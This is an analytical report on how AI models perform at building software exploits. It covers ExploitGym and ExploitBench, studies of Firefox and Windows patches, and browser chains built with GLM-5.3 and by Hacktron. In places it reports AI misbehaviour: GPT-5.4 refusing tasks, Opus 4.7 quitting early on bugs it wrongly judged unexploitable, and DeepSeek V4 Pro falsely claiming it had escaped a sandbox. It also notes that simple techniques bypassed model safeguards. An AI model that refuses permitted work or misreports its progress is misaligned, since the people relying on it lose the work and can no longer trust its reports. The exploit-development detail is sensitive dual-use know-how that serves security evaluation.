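*ExploitGym* is a larger benchmark from three American universities and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs ("userspace software") such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the old source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. The patch is available but withheld by default.

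The agent has two hours to fetch a secret from a separate machine or container running the vulnerable software. It should be able to reach the secret only by running code with rights it isn't supposed to have. An AI judge then reads the agent's work and decides whether it used the intended bug. For the main test, the team switched off the defences it could control, including randomised memory addresses and the V8 sandbox. It also ran the models without their companies' safety filters, where these existed. When the team turned OpenAI's filters back on, they blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.

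| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | All successes by the intended bug | All secrets fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

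Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a bug was not exploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Some low scores therefore reflect early stopping or refusals as well as skill.

No one knows how many of the tasks can be solved, because many of the bugs came from automated tools that look for crashes, and some may be impossible to exploit. All the models together solved 239 tasks, counting extra runs with a six-hour limit. In those longer runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks well past the second hour.

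#### The other 69

Mythos Preview fetched 226 secrets, but only 157 of them through the intended bug. The other 69 were also real break-ins, but by another route. In most of the unintended successes that the *ExploitGym* team examined, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the intended bug would not work and searched the program for another. A few agents fed the program large numbers of generated inputs to find one.

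Whether such a break-in should count depends on the question. A company deciding how urgently to install a patch needs to know what an attacker can do with the bug it fixes, so it should count the 69 as failures. Someone asking whether the agent can break into an outdated program should count them as successes. The choice also affects how the models compare, since Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 31% when counting only intended bugs but by 8% when counting all secrets fetched.

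Some of the 69 may show that the model can find unknown bugs, but the test programs are old versions. A flaw that was new to the task may have been public for years, and the agent could have known about it from training.

The split between 157 and 69 also depends on the judge. The team checked its judges against human experts on 58 successful attempts, 28 of which used an unrelated bug. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated bugs and made no other mistakes. For most models the team used both judges and had people review disagreements, but the Mythos Preview runs had only the Claude judge. If it wrongly accepted the same share of unrelated exploits there, about five of the 157 belong in the other group. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors, but it suggests that 157 is close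 to right.

#### Switching the defences on

The team then reran the tasks each model had solved, this time with the defences on.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models solved nothing. The defences stopped about 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and 94% of GPT-5.4's. A test without them therefore makes the weaker models look closer to the strong ones than they would be against real software. The defences' true effect is probably a little smaller, because an agent can fail a task the second time by bad luck, and the team did not retest the models on tasks they had failed the first time.

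In one V8 task, the starting input made the bug look less serious than it was, because it crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. GPT-5.4 worked out that the underlying mistake could corrupt memory in the normal version too, and built an exploit that ran code there with the defences off. It could no longer do so with the defences back on, so the first success alone would make the bug look more serious than it was.

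The two benchmarks' V8 results are hard to compare directly. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym with the defences on, and on 18 of 41 in ExploitBench without reminders. ExploitBench has a different selection of bugs, supplies the patch and allows three trials, while ExploitGym counts only tasks solved on the first attempt. ExploitGym's success check is broader because an agent can pass by making the engine start an existing helper program that reads the secret, whereas ExploitBench requires the agent's own code to run on the engine's main thread.

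### Crash scores and exploit scores in newer models

Newer models have done much better on both benchmarks. *GLM-5.3*, the description that the Chinese company Z.ai published with its August 2026 model, lists these results alongside CyberGym's crash scores. The ExploitGym figures are out of 869 tasks.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
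| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 105 | 130 | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 181 | 247 | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 216 | 293 | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 36 | 70 | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5% | 14 | 26 | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 80 | 120 | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 29 | 39 | 24.4% |

Z.ai lists the Mythos 5 results under Fable 5, the version Anthropic sells to the public. The security firm FireCompass explains that Anthropic's 78% on ExploitBench belongs to Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use, and that Fable 5 passes hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also attributes the CyberGym score to Mythos 5.

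GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 on CyberGym by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of 1,507 bugs. A score near 84% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the two models are effectively tied. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 leads by almost 24 points.

ExploitBench percentages are the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model reached, not the share of bugs it exploited, according to Epoch AI. An agent that reached every capability in tiers 5, 4 and 3 on every bug but never left the engine sandbox would score 9 out of 16, or 56%. GLM-5.3's score is just below that, so the score alone doesn't show that it ever escaped. It probably did sometimes, because even Mythos Preview failed to trigger four of the bugs, and GLM-5.3 would have needed higher scores on other bugs to make up for similar failures. Mythos 5 must have escaped in about half of cases or more to reach 78.0%.

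The gap may be a little larger than it looks, because Z.ai pooled the capabilities from GLM-5.3's three trials before averaging. The public leaderboard averages the trials separately, which gives a lower figure. On the leaderboard's measure, Mythos Preview scored 9.55 out of 16 (60%) without reminders, according to The Decoder.

The models in the table score within about seven points of each other on CyberGym, but on ExploitBench they range from 24% to 78%. Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 have almost the same crash score, yet Opus 4.8 built nearly six times as many exploits in two hours on ExploitGym. Epoch AI found the same problem with older hacking tests, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the top even though Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

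Training and software can also raise a crash score. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Tencent (2026) put the older GLM-5.1 into a system of cooperating agents, where it scored 84.0% on CyberGym, compared with 68.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. In ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 had succeeded on four tasks with Claude Code. Tencent's system might have raised that number too, but matching Mythos 5's CyberGym score does not show that a model can build exploits as well as Mythos 5 can.

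Newer models have outscored those in the table on ExploitGym. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. OpenAI announced a new security model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the model's ExploitGym score as 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A score of 48.5% would be between 420 and 436 tasks, depending on whether OpenAI used 869 tasks or all 898.

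OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on a larger set of Linux bugs. According to Bot Mutiny, the model reproduced 1,724 of them and built working exploits for 948, while GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same software. GPT-6 Cyber therefore exploited 55% of the bugs it reproduced. Some of the other 776 may not be exploitable, so its success rate on the exploitable bugs it reproduced was at least 55%.

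## Tests on fresh patches: Firefox and the Windows kernel

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, giving them roughly the material an attacker would have had on the day each fix came out. This test was closer to an attacker's situation than ExploitBench, which includes the regression test when there is one, or ExploitGym, which normally supplies a crash and withholds the patch.

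### Firefox: 18 engine patches

Fifteen of the Firefox fixes shipped in version 148 on 24 February 2026, and the other three shipped in version 149 a month later. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because they already had test software and a grading program from earlier work with Mozilla. They also consider it close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them. They argue that if attackers can build exploits within Firefox's patch gap, most other software is worse off.

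For each bug, the agent received the source diff, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating. It also received two copies of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release with it, both of which included a memory-error detector. The researchers removed the regression test from the diff and withheld the advisory and the original finder's crashing input. The agent worked in a Linux container with a command line and a text editor but no internet access.

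The agent first had to write a script that crashed the old engine but not the patched one. Six models each had three attempts per bug, and each attempt could use up to three million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview crashed the engine on 14 of the 18 bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and the older Opus 4.5 on two.

Mythos Preview's fastest crash took about 12 minutes. It had produced 13 crashes within 40 minutes, and its last took roughly three hours. Opus 4.8 took about 80 minutes to produce its 11 crashes, although SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that the first came after only eight minutes. These times apply if a separate agent works on each bug and all the agents start together. A single agent that spent at least 12 minutes on each of 13 bugs would need more than two and a half hours.

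If only the old copy crashes, the agent probably triggered the intended bug in most cases, because it was working from the diff for that particular bug. Xiao and colleagues say such a crash confirms this, but version 148 fixed at least 15 engine bugs at once, so the agent could have triggered a different one.

The researchers then ran the three best models 50 times on each bug. Mythos Preview caused a crash all 50 times on seven bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Fifty successes in 50 attempts mean that the true success rate is very probably above 94%. An attacker can succeed with a much lower rate, because a script that fails on the attacker's own copy of Firefox alerts nobody and another attempt uses only tokens. The 50-run test is more useful for comparing models, because the totals of 14 bugs for Mythos Preview and 11 for Opus 4.8 make the two look closer than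 they were.

#### From crash to exploit

In the second stage, the script had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript in the engine cannot normally open, and to do so only on the old copy. Each attempt started from a crash found in the first stage and had a fresh budget of three million tokens. With three attempts per crash, Mythos Preview built eight different exploits, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The other two models built none.

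Xiao and colleagues calculated the time for each exploit by adding the time of the model's fastest crash on that bug to the time of its fastest exploit, so each model apparently started from its own crashes. If so, Mythos Preview turned 8 of its 14 crashes into exploits, and Opus 4.8 turned 2 of its 11. Part of this gap could be luck because there were so few bugs, but Mythos Preview had a similar lead over other models on ExploitBench.

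Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The fix for the bug behind that first exploit was in Mozilla's public code 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. An attacker who used the model on the day of the fix would have had a working exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the update. This is a projection, because the team used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until April.

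### Windows: 21 kernel patches

For Windows, the agents got the compiled files from before and after each update instead of source code. They also got the output of a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into approximate source code. This output is much harder to read than the original because a decompiler cannot recover most variable names and types. The agents were also given Microsoft's public list of function names, a comparison showing which functions had changed, and the advisory. The researchers prepared the decompiled code and comparisons in advance, which took about two hours of computing for all the files.

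All 21 bugs allowed privilege escalation. Xiao and colleagues chose this type because success is easy to check. The agent's program starts in a restricted account, and a successful exploit moves it to SYSTEM, the account with full control of Windows. A standard command shows which account the program is running under.

Each agent attacked a running copy of Windows Server 2025 with the vulnerable files installed. The team configured this machine to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory bug. Simple scripts compiled the agent's code, ran it on the machine and reported whether the kernel had crashed. The team reran each submission on a fresh machine, and an AI judge rejected exploits that relied on a different bug or cheated, for example by replacing the command that shows the account name.

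With three attempts per bug, Mythos Preview crashed the kernel on 18 of the 21 bugs. Its first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 came within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. Opus 4.8 crashed the kernel on 15 bugs, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 13 each. Only Mythos Preview gained full privileges, on eight bugs, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit.

Opus 4.8 came close to a privilege escalation in several attempts. It built primitives for reading and writing kernel memory at addresses of its choice, and it found a leak that revealed the kernel's randomised address. These are most of the parts it needed, but it never managed to combine them. It scored zero, the same as a model that could not even crash the kernel would have scored. A skilled person might well have been able to complete the exploit from what Opus 4.8 had built.

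| | Firefox (18 bugs) | Windows (21 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, crashes | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) |
| Mythos Preview, exploits | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Opus 4.8, crashes | 11 (61%) | 15 (71%) |
| Opus 4.8, exploits | 2 (11%) | 0 |

Both models triggered crashes for a larger share of the Windows bugs than of the Firefox bugs, although Xiao and colleagues describe the Windows task as substantially harder because the source code is missing. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different kinds of bugs and only the Windows agents had the advisory. The advisory may have offset the difficulty of working without source code.

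### How far the results carry over to real attacks

To make exploits simple to check, the researchers ran Firefox's JavaScript engine as a standalone program, without the browser's process sandbox. The eight exploits therefore show that Mythos Preview could take over the engine, but not that it could read files on a Firefox user's computer. Removing one of Firefox's main defences weakens the argument that the browser, with its quick updates, is close to the best case for defenders.

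flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* made the same objection to an earlier Anthropic test, complaining that "The Firefox test is not Firefox." That test appeared in Mythos Preview's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a new model's abilities and risks. The model had to exploit 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, again in a standalone engine. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4%.

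flyingpenguin also objected that Mythos Preview had not found the bugs itself. That is a fair point about a claim to find zero-days, but a test on patched bugs leaves out most of that search on purpose. The June study also avoids the problem with the two easy bugs. It counts each bug once however many attempts succeed, so two easy bugs can add only two to the total. The objection to the standalone engine still applies.

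The Windows exploits are also not full chains, since each uses a single kernel bug. Code in a browser's restricted process has fewer rights than the ordinary account used in the test and may not be able to reach the vulnerable part of the kernel, so an attacker could not simply add one of these exploits to a browser exploit. The judge also allowed set-up steps that Microsoft documents for administrators, so some exploits may work only on machines with particular settings.

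The published times are the best of three attempts. Each Firefox time is the sum of the fastest time to a crash and the fastest time to an exploit, which came from separate runs with separate budgets. An attacker could reproduce such a time by running three agents at each stage and using the first working crash to start the exploit stage. This is realistic for an attacker with money, because it is easy to tell when a script has succeeded. Someone who runs one agent once can expect to wait longer and fail more often. The consistency run measured only crashes, so it doesn't show how much more often.

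An attack also involves finding vulnerable targets, delivering the exploit to them and avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers none of this, but argue that exploit development was the step most limited by a shortage of experts. They turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so an ordinary customer who asked for the same exploits might have been refused.

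#### Crashes reported as exploits

Some reports of the study confused crashes with exploits. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* said that the model had developed exploits for 18 of the 21 Windows bugs, the first in 31 minutes, but those figures are for crashes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gave the correct number of exploits, eight, but said the longest took about 5.7 hours, while SecurityWeek reported that they took up to 18 hours. Axios may have used the time of the slowest crash, which was just under six hours.

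The study's conclusion also fails to separate crashes from working exploits. It says that a lone operator without special expertise can turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. That time and cost are about right for the Windows crashes, but the Windows exploits cost $15,700 and covered 8 of the 21 bugs, and even the Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. The operator would also need the test machines, decompiled code and scripts that Anthropic's specialists had prepared, though others could reuse these once somebody had built them.

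Even at 18 hours, an attacker would be well ahead of most organisations. Xiao and colleagues say that the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before Windows Autopatch delivered the update to any device. Their figures do not quite support this, because Autopatch takes seven days to reach 90% of devices and some get the update sooner. But many machines would still have been exposed for days after the last exploit was ready.

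### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's advisories rate how likely attackers are to exploit each bug, which helps administrators decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of the 14 and gained full privileges through one of those rated "Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do and may have to change them as models this capable become widely available.

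The 13 crashes are weak evidence for this, because the ratings concern exploitation rather than crashes. They do show that the ratings were poor predictors of how hard the bugs were to trigger. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of the 14 low-rated bugs and 5 of the 7 others.

The eight privilege escalations are better evidence, but the study mentions the rating of only one. The other figures set a minimum. If the model exploited only bugs that it could also crash, at most five of the eight came from the higher-rated group, so at least three had low ratings. That leaves a wide range of possibilities:

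| Exploited bugs with low ratings | Success on the 14 low-rated bugs | Success on the 7 others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the minimum) | 21% | 71% |
| 5 | 36% | 43% |
| 8 (the maximum) | 57% | 0% |

At the minimum, the ratings would still have separated easier bugs from harder ones, and Microsoft would mainly need to raise its estimates for every bug. With five or more, the ratings would have been little or no help in predicting what the model could do. A full list of the exploited bugs and their ratings would settle this.

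These ratings also reflect both how hard an exploit is to build and whether attackers will bother to build it. A successful laboratory exploit is evidence only about the difficulty. Attackers ignore most bugs, including easy ones, because they need only one that works, so a bug rated "Unlikely" may never appear in a real attack even though a model can exploit it. But attackers have been selective partly because expert time was scarce. If a model can build an exploit for $2,000 without taking up a week of someone's time, attackers have less reason to skip the difficult bugs.

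Microsoft now issues more than 1,000 fixes in some months, so administrators cannot ignore the ratings and treat every bug as urgent. Microsoft could have an agent try to exploit each bug before the update ships, and consider the result when rating the bug. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence than a success, since a better model or a few more attempts might produce an exploit.

### Replications and newer models

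In *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026), the security company Anyday describes giving GLM-5.3 the advisories and patches for hundreds of fixed bugs in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it on their own hardware, so this tests what attackers can do without access to a restricted model. The model produced at least a crash for more than 200 bugs, at a median cost of $25.42.

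Anyday's work is the closest thing to a replication, and it suggests that Anthropic's results do not depend on one company's models. It can't confirm the rates, because Anyday doesn't give the exact number of bugs it tried or the number of working exploits. Its count of more than 200 "exploited" bugs includes those where the model only caused a crash. Anyday also sells security services based on the results, so it has a reason to present them favorably.

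In one case that Anyday describes in detail, its system gained full privileges through a Linux networking bug for $48.65. That is about a fortieth of the $2,000 that Anthropic paid per Windows exploit, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic divided its total bill by the number of successes, while Anyday gives the cost of one successful run. The Linux bug also came with readable source code.

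On Origin's blog, a Windows security researcher describes building similar tools. One program turns each monthly Windows update into diff reports for a language model. A second gives the reports to an agent based on Claude, which works with a virtual machine and a kernel debugger until it has a verified proof of concept. One person with the relevant expertise could therefore build much of what the Windows test required.

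Anthropic has since released several stronger models without publishing their scores on these 18 Firefox and 21 Windows bugs. Its system cards now report results on other tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox 147 test. These results show that models' skills at finding and exploiting bugs do not always improve together. Anthropic found Opus 5, released in July, better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's hacking tests.

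The newest published result on known bugs covers only finding them, not exploiting them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An unreleased research model provides clearer evidence of progress in exploitation. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that the company built with this model, including one that runs an attacker's code through Chrome after a single click. Mythos Preview's eight exploits out of 18 and eight out of 21 are therefore probably well below what the best models could now do with the same patches.

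## Full browser chains built from public fixes

The browser tests described so far stop at the JavaScript engine. To reach the user's files, an attacker must also escape the process sandbox in the same version of the browser.

Skilled people find it hard to build a full chain. Two groups attacked Firefox at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025, a contest in which researchers attack popular software, and Mozilla wrote that neither escaped the sandbox. Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude was not yet building full chains either. Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits from hundreds of attempts at dozens of bugs, and the one Anthropic described worked only with some of a modern browser's defences removed. By October a model that anyone can download was attacking Firefox with its defences in place.

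### Six Firefox releases

Ament and colleagues set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They used GLM-5.3 and every Firefox version that was current between 17 September and 26 October. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the versions were 156.0, 157.0, 158.0 and the dot release that followed each.

For each version, the agent got a copy of the browser, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day of release, including Mozilla's development code. The researchers told the agent to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and did not intervene after that. The agent had to recognise the security fixes, which Mozilla describes in the code as ordinary improvements, and decide which to use and how to combine them.

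The agent had to build a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The attack had to work when the visitor loaded the page, without a download or a permission prompt. Reading files doesn't give an attacker full control of the machine, but it would let them steal saved passwords and login cookies and sign in to some services as the victim.

GLM-5.3 managed this on all six versions. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. On average, a new version replaced the old one after a little under a week, so an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had more than four days to use the exploit.

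In one attempt, the agent spotted an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still kept it from reaching the file. The agent then worked through a series of crashes, dropped several approaches and added more stages until visiting the page was enough to give it the file.

The $1,000 figure excludes most of what the study cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on model fees for Firefox, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. Six successes at $1,000 each account for about 6% of that. An attacker could avoid some of the remaining cost, because someone attacking the current version doesn't need to reconstruct what was public on a past date. But part of the money probably went on learning how to instruct and equip the agent, and an attacker starting from nothing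 would have to pay for that too. The six-out-of-six result counts versions, so some individual attempts may have failed.

None of the companies that supplied the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic similarly found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it is useful that an outside group's findings agree.

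GLM-5.3 was also well short of the best model available. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### The bug without a published fix

Against the most recent browser versions, GLM-5.3 always combined a bug that had a published fix with an undisclosed one. The first bug gave the agent limited control inside the browser. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux news site, the second let the attack escape the isolated page process.

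The test of what an agent can do with public fixes had therefore become partly a test of finding zero-days. If Mozilla had hidden every fix until the day it shipped, the agent would have lost its way into the browser, though it would still have had a way out. The six successes are thus weaker evidence that publishing fixes early is dangerous than they seem, and stronger evidence of the model's ability to find bugs.

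How much more is hard to judge. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found the unpublished bug again, unaided, in every attempt on these versions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But because the attacks all used this bug, they are evidence of one zero-day found many times, not of several different ones. Mozilla fixed the bug in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make such attacks considerably harder. On version 159, GLM-5.3 might find another way out, or its success rate might collapse. Repeating the test on a few later releases would help to settle this.

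Differential grading does not catch the problem. An attack that uses one published and one unpublished bug still passes, because it works on the old version and fails on the new one once the vendor has fixed either bug. Evaluators who want to limit a test to known bugs could run the attack on a copy of the browser built with every public fix except the one for the bug that lets the attacker in. If the attack still works there, it is getting through the remaining barriers without using any other publicly fixed bug.

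Whether to count such an attack depends on what the test is meant to measure, as it did with the unintended bugs in *ExploitGym*. A real attacker would use any available bug, but evaluators comparing how well models work from patches should count these attacks separately.

### Whether published fixes are enough

Every bug in a chain made only of n-days must have a public fix that is missing from the version under attack. Antipov (2026) explains in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that the simplest Firefox chain needs two bugs, one to run code in the process that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox around that process.

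Firefox updates often contain fixes of both kinds. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 153 (2026) lists sandbox escapes alongside memory bugs in other components. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) describes the same mixture in one of the releases that Epoch AI attacked. Two weeks later, Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159. Some of the increase comes from a change in reporting. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them under one CVE number.

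Most of these fixes would be useless in a given chain. A sandbox escape has to be reachable from the process the attacker has taken over and work on the victim's operating system. The bug must already exist in the version under attack. Someone working on release day also can't use a fix that reaches the public code three days later.

A calculation with invented rates shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that fixes appear in the public code at random, with an average of one a week for usable engine bugs and one every four weeks for usable sandbox escapes. Each fix waits two weeks before it ships. At any moment, the chance that at least one engine fix is waiting is 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%, and for a sandbox fix it is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 39%. If the two kinds arrive independently, an attacker has both kinds to work from about 34% of the time.

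If the vendor ships every fix after one week instead, the attacker's chance of having an engine bug falls to 63%, the chance of having the other bug falls to 22%, and the chance of having both falls to 14%. Halving the wait cuts the chance of having an engine bug by only about a quarter, but it cuts the chance of having a complete pair by well over half. Faster releases therefore do more against chains than against single exploits.

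Mozilla plans to go further and keep the waits from overlapping. Antipov reports that Mozilla wants to release fixes for different layers of defence at different times, so that each published patch reveals only one part of a chain. The attacker would have to find the other part without a patch as a guide, in code that Mozilla has already searched with leading AI models. Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer, says this means coordinating several development processes and that the company does not want to delay fixes to do it. Mozilla has not announced a date. Ament and colleagues similarly recommend that vendors avoid patching several bugs at once if an attacker could chain them.

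Staggered fixes would help against attackers who can build exploits from fixes but cannot find their own sandbox escape. They would not have stopped the attacks that used the unpublished bug, because only half of each chain came from a patch. Mozilla has also gone back to withholding regression tests until the fix ships, which makes each patch less informative to everyone.

It is not certain that anyone has built a full chain against an up-to-date browser using only n-days. Ament and colleagues mention the unpublished bug only for the most recent versions, which suggests that published fixes may have been enough for the earlier ones, but the Russian report says that the model used the bug every time. If published fixes were enough for even one of the six, that attack would be the clearest example so far.

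### Hacktron's chains

The timing hardly matters for software that is far out of date, because an old version lacks every fix made since its release. The security company Hacktron showed this in spring 2026 with the chat program Discord. Its desktop app contains its own copy of Chrome, which was then at version 138, nine major versions behind.

A Hacktron researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 build an attack from two known bugs. The first gave control of memory inside V8's sandbox, and the second broke out of that sandbox. Google had fixed the sandbox escape in autumn 2025, months before anyone reported the memory bug in March 2026. An up-to-date Chrome would therefore never have lacked both published fixes at once, but the copy of Chrome bundled with Discord did.

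The work took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The model tried 27 approaches that failed. The researcher never used the debugger or explained how to exploit anything, but did shut down sessions that were making no progress and eventually chose both bugs. Epoch AI's agent made those choices itself. Discord's main window also has no process sandbox. Hacktron says an app with one would require a third bug, and even against Discord an attacker would need a flaw in its website to deliver the attack.

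About three months later, Pedhapati tried the same thing on a recent version, Chrome 149, in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which split most of the work among 74 copies of itself, built an exploit from several published V8 fixes with what Pedhapati calls "limited nudges". Pedhapati stopped two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol Medium and Grok 4.5, when they got stuck at the engine sandbox. All the bugs in Sol Ultra's exploit are in V8, so it doesn't escape the process sandbox, though Pedhapati calls it a full chain. The exploit still shows that a recent browser can be missing published fixes for two barriers at once.

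Hacktron also used known Chrome bugs against a live target. *Breaking into PostHog*, by Jaiswal, describes how the analytics company PostHog took screenshots on its servers using an outdated version of Chrome with its process sandbox switched off. With a good deal of human guidance, Claude wrote an exploit that reached a server holding the credentials for PostHog's main database.

| | Epoch AI, Firefox | Hacktron, Discord | Hacktron, Chrome 149 | Hacktron, PostHog |
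|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Opus 4.6, then 4.8 |
| Escaped a process sandbox | Yes | No, the target had none | No | No, the target had none |
| Used only bugs with published fixes | Not on the most recent versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human help | First instruction only | About 20 hours | Limited | Extensive |
| Time | 12 to 48 hours | A week | Three days | About 36 hours |
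| Model fees | About $1,000 per version | $2,283 | $1,597 | Not stated |

Jaiswal then gave the PostHog exploit to other models as a test in five stages. Grok 4.5 completed it in under two hours without a hint. Three open-weight models did not finish, but the stages showed differences between them that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. Kimi 2.7 and GLM-5.2 escaped the engine sandbox but could not complete the last stage even with help. DeepSeek V4 Pro never escaped it, though it repeatedly reported that it had.

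### Retrying a stage or the whole chain

Scores for full chains also depend heavily on where the agent may start again after a failure. Suppose a chain has three stages, and the agent succeeds at them with chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If every stage has to work in a single pass, the chance of success is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12.

An evaluator who allows three passes from the beginning, and counts the chain if any of them works, will see a success rate of

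1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 0.32.

Now suppose the agent gets three tries at each stage and keeps whatever it has already achieved:

(1 − 0.2³) × (1 − 0.5³) × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 0.99 × 0.88 × 0.66 ≈ 0.57.

Either way, the agent runs a stage at most nine times, but saving its progress nearly doubles the success rate. Attackers can also save their progress. In Ament and colleagues' 48-hour attempts, the agent could return to a failed stage without starting over, so one of their attempts is much more generous than a single pass.

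The calculation assumes that each try is independent of earlier tries at the same stage and of the results at other stages. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a bug tends to misunderstand it again, and some bugs cannot provide what the next stage requires. In an extreme case, the last stage would always work for 30% of bugs and never work for the rest.

| | Independent tries | Last stage possible for only 30% of bugs |
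|---|---|---|
| One pass | 12% | 12% |
| Up to three passes | 32% | 24% |
| Up to three tries at each stage | 57% | 26% |

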